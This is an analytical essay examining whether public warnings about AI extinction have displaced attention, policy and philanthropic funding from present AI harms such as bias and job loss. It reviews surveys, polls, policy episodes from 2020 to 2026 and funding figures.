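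No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. A later study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026, before and after the event, on how large the existential risk was and how much priority the world should give it. Such a survey can show whether an hour of argument changes minds about extinction, which five headlines may be too brief to do. But it tests the distraction hypothesis only if it also includes questions about present harm, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical of the public.

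### Messages meant to mobilise people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation.

In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Everyone therefore saw each message about three times on average, in different company. The themes finished in roughly this order:

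1. jobs;
2. children;
3. weapons of mass destruction;
4. inequality and mental health;
5. existential risk.

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, the method forces people to choose between messages. But its scores are relative, so they can't be compared with Hoes and Gilardi's coefficients as effect sizes. A score of zero means people picked a message as best about as often as worst. The scores cannot show how many people would sign a petition after reading a message, or whether a message about extinction would persuade more people than no message.

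Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one can also change the order. One message about mental health described AI as a good therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. It scored so low that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in their results.

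In a survey that Seismic ran in five countries in June 2025, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing this survey and others, put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% too. When asked about one worry at a time, people seem about equally willing to call each of these a concern, but far less willing to act on loss of control, the more distant one.

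Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these explanations apply to AI. Their focus groups also give a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about the issue but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected it with political action.

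Seismic's interest in mobilising people does not obviously bias the result against existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and hope that anger about present harm will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. They would presumably have welcomed evidence that warnings about extinction worked. But they chose both the messages and the strategy, so another team should test different wording before anyone treats the ranking of the messages as settled.

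Trippenbach and colleagues also reverse the critics' complaint, since they want to use concern about present harm to win support for policies against extinction. They offer some evidence from Google searches. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement produced a peak in searches for "AI extinction", but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose after news about a teenager's suicide involving a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly then, though one would expect them to fall if the two subjects were competing for attention. Search data are too erratic to support a stronger conclusion.

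### Opinion polls in 2026

In early 2026 many Americans were worried about AI, but few considered it a top political issue. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March. In that poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities.

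The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI, so only about 2% both expected it and listed AI. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that even people who believed the warnings rarely made AI a priority. Such a weak concern seems unlikely to have pushed other AI issues aside in voters' minds.

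In September 2026, people inside the AI companies issued a new round of warnings about extinction. The warnings were national news for weeks, which gave researchers something closer to a test of heavy exposure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 69% said they had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

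Polls in September and October found widespread concern about extinction, though the share of people concerned varied with the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

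Most people also worried more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a survey of 2,051 adults. However, concern about misuse is not necessarily concern about present harm, since misuse includes a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen.

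If the alarm had distracted people, concern about everyday harm should have fallen. Quinnipiac's figure for those expecting more harm than good in daily life was 53% in September, against 55% in March, which is within the margin of error. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. If the August sample was the same size, the margin of error on that change is about

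1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1277) ≈ 0.04

or 4 points, so the rise could be chance. Neither poll shows a large fall.

Concern in the Quinnipiac polls rose quickly until March and then stopped rising, which a supporter of the distraction hypothesis could cite as evidence. But most of the six months between the two polls passed before the September alarm, and the rise may have ended in the spring. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* reports that one present concern did grow over a longer period, with 53% of Americans highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Some or all of that increase may also have come before the alarm.

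Different worries also tend to go together. The ABC News poll gives the share of each political group that saw a high risk of each of three outcomes.

| High risk of | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The group most worried about extinction was also the most worried about the other two. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Outside the United States, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half of adults in each of six Western countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and that people were more inclined to expect it to destroy jobs than create them. A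 general distrust of AI could explain all these patterns, so they don't prove that one fear causes another, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if people could worry about only one risk at a time.

Americans want their government both to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults called each goal extremely or very important. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, so respondents were not simply calling everything important. But they did not have to divide a budget between the two goals, so the poll gives a government little guidance on which to fund first.

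## What happened to policy and funding, 2020 to 2026

If the institutional form of the distraction hypothesis is right, some officials and funders gave present harm less time or money because they, or those advising them, came to fear extinction. Several episodes since 2020 look like examples. Work on present harm can also lose support for reasons unrelated to extinction, so judging each episode requires knowing who asked for the change and why.

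### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She, Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, learned prejudices from more text than anyone could inspect, and produced fluent sentences that readers would mistake for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December the company said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her, as do Silva and Oduro. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader.

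Research on present harm lost ground when two of its best-known researchers lost their jobs at Google, which was building large models. Google's head of AI said the paper ignored relevant research, while Gebru's supporters pointed out that she had criticised a technology the company wanted to sell. Google did not give extinction as a reason, and the episode happened more than two years before warnings about extinction filled the news. It fits Whittaker's argument about researchers' dependence on industry much better than it fits the distraction hypothesis.

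Some people who fear extinction later ranked it above the subjects Gebru studied. Silva and Oduro quote a 2023 interview in which *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks in her paper. He replied that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responded to a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". A funder who agreed with Tegmark might stop paying for research on surveillance. The quotations show a motive for displacing such research, but not that anyone acted on it.

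### The pause letter and the Bletchley summit

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors replied at the end of the month that the real harm came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they trained their models and take responsibility for what their products did.

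Despite the dispute, the letter and the reply both supported watermarks to identify AI-generated material. The letter also called for independent audits and legal liability. No leading company paused. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that month that talk of hypothetical dangers was diverting resources and legislators' attention, praised the order's breadth.

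The summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 gives the critics a better case. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, leaving one to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The organisers had already said that they did not mean to play down bias or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national laws could handle them better.

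The British government called the summit to discuss the most advanced AI. Fear of catastrophe determined how it used the limited number of sessions, but without that fear there would probably have been no summit. Efforts to address present harms would have suffered more if the other processes had stalled. At least one continued, and in September 2024 Britain signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy.

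### An early check of the evidence

Late in 2023, an AI governance analyst who leaned towards the safety side examined whether concern about existential risk had displaced attention to present harms in policy, Google searches, social media and grants. Swoboda and colleagues later relied on the results. The policy evidence came mostly from Biden's executive order on AI and bills in Congress on subjects such as deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights.

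The analyst used the search data to estimate how a rise in searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Only four effects were distinguishable from zero. For each one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The analyst named only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, although the fall for "AI ethics" was also distinguishable from zero.

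Two gains and two losses do not indicate a general displacement, but they are also weak evidence against one, because the method assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search. A chatbot scandal, for example, could easily increase both. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher after the warnings than before, but interest in AI as a whole had also grown.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $1 million over three years to DAIR, Gebru's institute. In August 2023 it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, raising the annual amount by 65%, from about $333,000 to $550,000. The foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Because foundations take months to approve a grant, these decisions may have been well under way before the pause letter.

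Newer data support part of this. The number of ethics papers kept growing, though far more slowly than the number of safety papers, and foundations have since pledged more money for work on AI's effects on society. The policy evidence has held up less well, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing both the new attention to bias and the new safety reports.

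### Britain and the United States in 2025

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation at an AI summit in Paris, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Fortune (2025). Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's concern with risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

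People disagreed about how much had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was alarmed. The government institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. That is broadly right, but in 2024 the institute had also reported that models could give biased answers, so dropping bias did narrow its work.

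This looks like displacement, because a body that Britain had created out of concern about catastrophe stopped studying bias but kept studying loss of control, as its tests of Mythos 5 show. But ministers gave other reasons for the change. DSIT (2025), Kyle's department, called it a "reset" and connected it with national security and a recent plan to use AI to renew the country. Kyle said it would help "unleash AI and grow the economy", much as Vance had said in Paris. Some of the crimes on Kyle's list, such as fraud, are also present harms. The government kept the harms that counted as security issues and dropped bias, which a new American administration disliked, so it was not simply replacing present harms with future ones.

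The American changes are harder to blame on fear of extinction, because safety work lost support too.

- In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the US AI Safety Institute faced severe cuts, although Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had recently praised the agency it belonged to, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- In March NIST sent new terms to the institute's outside partners. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, explains that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and told them to make reducing "ideological bias" a priority. Biometric Update traces the change to Trump's January order on AI.
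- Later that year the government dropped "Safety" from the institute's name. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* notes that none of its staff had gone to Paris with Vance and that its first director had already left.
- In July Trump signed an order against "ideological agendas" in AI models that the government buys. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order counts diversity programmes and critical race theory among these agendas, and calls them "an existential threat to reliable AI".

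In its March revision, NIST cut references to both AI safety and fairness from the same document. Hostility to regulation and to diversity programmes explains this better than concern about extinction driving out concern about fairness, which would have left "AI safety" in place. That hostility also affected research grants. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation announced that it was cancelling awards that did not match its new priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation.

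This rival explanation cannot account for Bletchley, which took place under different governments. The two agendas' setbacks in 2025 were also unequal. The renamed American institute went on testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas the July order made some work on bias a commercial risk for any company that sells to the government. In both countries, officials could keep part of AI safety by calling it national security, but they could not do the same for work on discrimination. This gave safety an advantage without anyone having to argue that extinction mattered more.

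### Where the money went

Safety has received far more new philanthropic money than ethics. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

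In 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's existing harms, without giving a timetable. In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation announced that it and nine other foundations would spend $500 million over five years on Humanity AI, a programme covering democracy, education, culture, labour and security.

| Source of money | Main purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | Safety | $168 million |
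| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Safety | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Safety | On course for over $1 billion |
| All funders on Manifund's list, 2025 | Safety | About $566 million |
| All funders on Manifund's list, 2026 | Safety | About $1.85 billion expected |
| Ten foundations, 2023 pledge | Present harm | Over $200 million, no timetable |
| Humanity AI, 2025 pledge | AI's effects on society | $500 million over five years |

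Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, so the safety funders expected to give more than 18 times as much in 2026. The ratio is rough, partly because Manifund's list counts some money twice, when one funder passes it to another, and the 2026 total is a forecast. That forecast includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of these grants by 1 November and whose programme also covers AI's effects on young people. Humanity AI is only one source of money for ethics, and some of its grants will go to schools and artists rather than to research on harm.

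Individual grants differ even more. In May 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced Humanity AI's first $18 million in grants. Causeartist reports that nine organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, received $500,000 each. Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, is 320 times as large as DAIR's.

A gap this large reflects wealthy donors' priorities. It is evidence of displacement only if the money would otherwise have gone to ethics, which seems unlikely for the largest donors. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, a charity that looks for cost-effective ways to help the world's poor, and its other large causes are global health and farm animal welfare. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving normally donates the shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.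 If its donors stopped believing in AI catastrophe, more of their money would probably go to mosquito nets than to research on biased hiring. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which do fund that research, have joined in pledging more.

Funding could still weaken AI ethics by drawing researchers away from it. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. If a researcher gives up a project on fairness to accept, ethics loses a worker even though no foundation has cut a grant. Nobody seems to have counted such moves. Asking recipients what they did before would be a simple way to start.

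Public money is harder to compare, because governments pay for much ethics research through ordinary university grants. Britain allows a rough comparison. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models, later renamed the AI Safety Institute. Two months later its research funder announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a university programme. Safety received about three times as much, but both sums were new, and both came during the first wave of warnings about extinction. More recent public schemes mentioned by Manifund favour safety. The British institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, part of it from companies and charities. AI Forge, an American programme, offers universities about $1.5 million per award for work on controlling and understanding models.

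### What the rules cover

Silva and Oduro find a similar imbalance in companies' frontier safety frameworks. These generally set triggers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for loss of control, but most have none for discrimination. Such a framework might require a company to delay a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but not one that rated black job applicants lower.

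Part of the reason is that these rules address dangerous abilities, whereas even a simple program can discriminate, as Obermeyer and colleagues found. Some companies deal with bias through other policies. Two exceptions include it in the framework itself. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory results.

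When companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023, they had no equivalent rules on discrimination to replace, so the omission is not displacement in the simplest sense. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the tests determine which research can attract money and publication. This is plausible, but to check it one would have to follow particular tests from a framework to a grant, which their count of papers does not do.

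The European Union's AI Act, which legislators wrote in stages, addresses both agendas. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before the pause letter. The proposal concentrated on uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and required developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. During 2023, when warnings about extinction were at their height, negotiators added duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

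Legislators kept the EU AI Act's rules on discrimination when they added rules on systemic risk. Some protections became weaker in the final negotiations. The European Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition by police in public places, but national governments won exceptions for cases such as terrorism and missing people. Those governments wanted to help their police, which is a familiar reason for surveillance and has little to do with superintelligence.

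The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives the critics better evidence. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The final version, from July 2025, requires every signatory to assess the other three risks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination now falls under risks to fundamental rights, which companies have to consider only when they look for further dangers. Fear of extinction is only one possible cause of this change, because companies had lobbied for a shorter code and other parts of the Act already dealt with discrimination. The drafters' notes and the comments they received would help to settle the cause.

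Elsewhere, officials have paid little attention to superintelligence. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, examined eight documents in which the World Health Organization tried to anticipate new technology. They rarely mentioned superhuman or existentially dangerous AI, and did so mainly in introductions. They dealt with particular medical uses and with problems such as poor data, bias and unequal access. But six of the eight date from 2021 or 2022, before warnings about existential danger became prominent, so they are a weak test of whether such warnings displace other concerns.

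### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that two of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks said developers continued because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win.

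Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts within about two days, and Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reported 153 million views in the first 36 hours. News that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real systems that summer had already made people uneasy. A few days after the posts, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development worldwide.

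The science journalist Philip Ball argued in Prospect that a junior researcher's warning caused such a stir because journalists let the AI industry set the terms of debate. Bostrom and others, he noted, had given much the same warning for years. He quoted Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In Ball's account, reporters listen in amazement to people from the industry, whether they predict paradise or doom, and treat outside critics as token sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that if governments design regulation around a fantasy about the future, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

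Bender's complaint is about who gets heard, and one could test it by counting the guests on news programmes. One interview is evidence against it. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), the presenter asked Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of people refusing new machines, about Coxon's claims. He talked instead about data centres that raise people's bills and cut off clean water, and about companies that profit from seeming all-powerful. He might not have been on the programme without the alarm about extinction. But the presenter still framed the subject as a question about extinction, and critics who have to start there have less time to discuss other issues.

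People can share Bender's objection to the industry's dominance whether or not they fear extinction. In November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who agreed with much of the warning but noticed that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down. Fithian wanted an immediate halt to training new frontier models, and said that debate should stop "taking its cues from the AI industry". Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist, also wanted attention on the people who control AI, but her reason was that she thinks there is no risk of superintelligence arriving.

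Stilgoe's warning is about laws, and politicians have begun to propose some. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a British bill to ban superintelligence. The MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so it must have been in preparation before then. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans, and says the group had been showing a draft bill to congressional offices for months. The alarm helped an existing campaign, so Coxon does not deserve credit for every proposal that followed.

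In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. Sanders has also continued to address present concerns. In November he called for both the ban and a national halt to building data centres in the same statement, and blamed the greed of technology companies for both problems. Representative Yassamin Ansari, however, said that reining in the leading laboratories and banning superintelligence should be "our top priority in Congress". If her colleagues took that literally, bills on wages or discrimination would have to wait, though nobody has yet shown that any did.

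The critics' views also vary more than the dispute suggests. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on existing harms, says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects when AGI gets outsized attention while capable models already in use need governing.

The alarm may test the rival explanation for the 2025 cuts. Vance, who had argued in Paris against strict regulation, told AI companies in September 2026, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". If Washington restores its support for safety and leaves fairness work as it is, critics could reasonably say that warnings about extinction helped safety work but not fairness work. But the same result would also follow if politicians of both parties feared extinction but remained divided over diversity programmes.

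### The missing comparison

None of these episodes shows what would have happened without the warnings. If E₁ is the support that present-harm work received and E₀ is what it would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, the amount displaced is

D = E₀ − E₁

and only E₁ is on record. Suppose foundations' spending on ethics rose from $40 million to $100 million a year. If it would otherwise have reached $130 million, the warnings displaced $30 million despite the growth. If it would have reached only $70 million, they brought in $30 million. The published totals fit either story. The same problem affects the policy cases, since nobody knows what a British government would have done about bias in 2025 if it had never founded a safety institute.

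Well-known cases are also a biased sample. People remember Gebru's dismissal and the Bletchley summit because others protested at the time. There would be no public record of an official who chose to hire a specialist in biological weapons instead of one in discrimination, or of an official who first became interested in AI out of worry about extinction and later wrote a rule about hiring software.

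To look for signs that concern about extinction displaced funding for AI ethics, researchers could compare foundations that funded ethics before 2023 and later began to discuss extinction with similar foundations that did not. If, for example, the first group raised its ethics spending by 40% over three years and the second by 60%, the 20-percentage-point difference would suggest displacement even though both groups spent more. The comparison would be sound only if ethics spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2023. Foundations could strengthen the evidence by releasing their records of rejected applications, which would show whether projects on present harms lost to projects on extinction, lost to unrelated causes, or were rejected because the money ran out.
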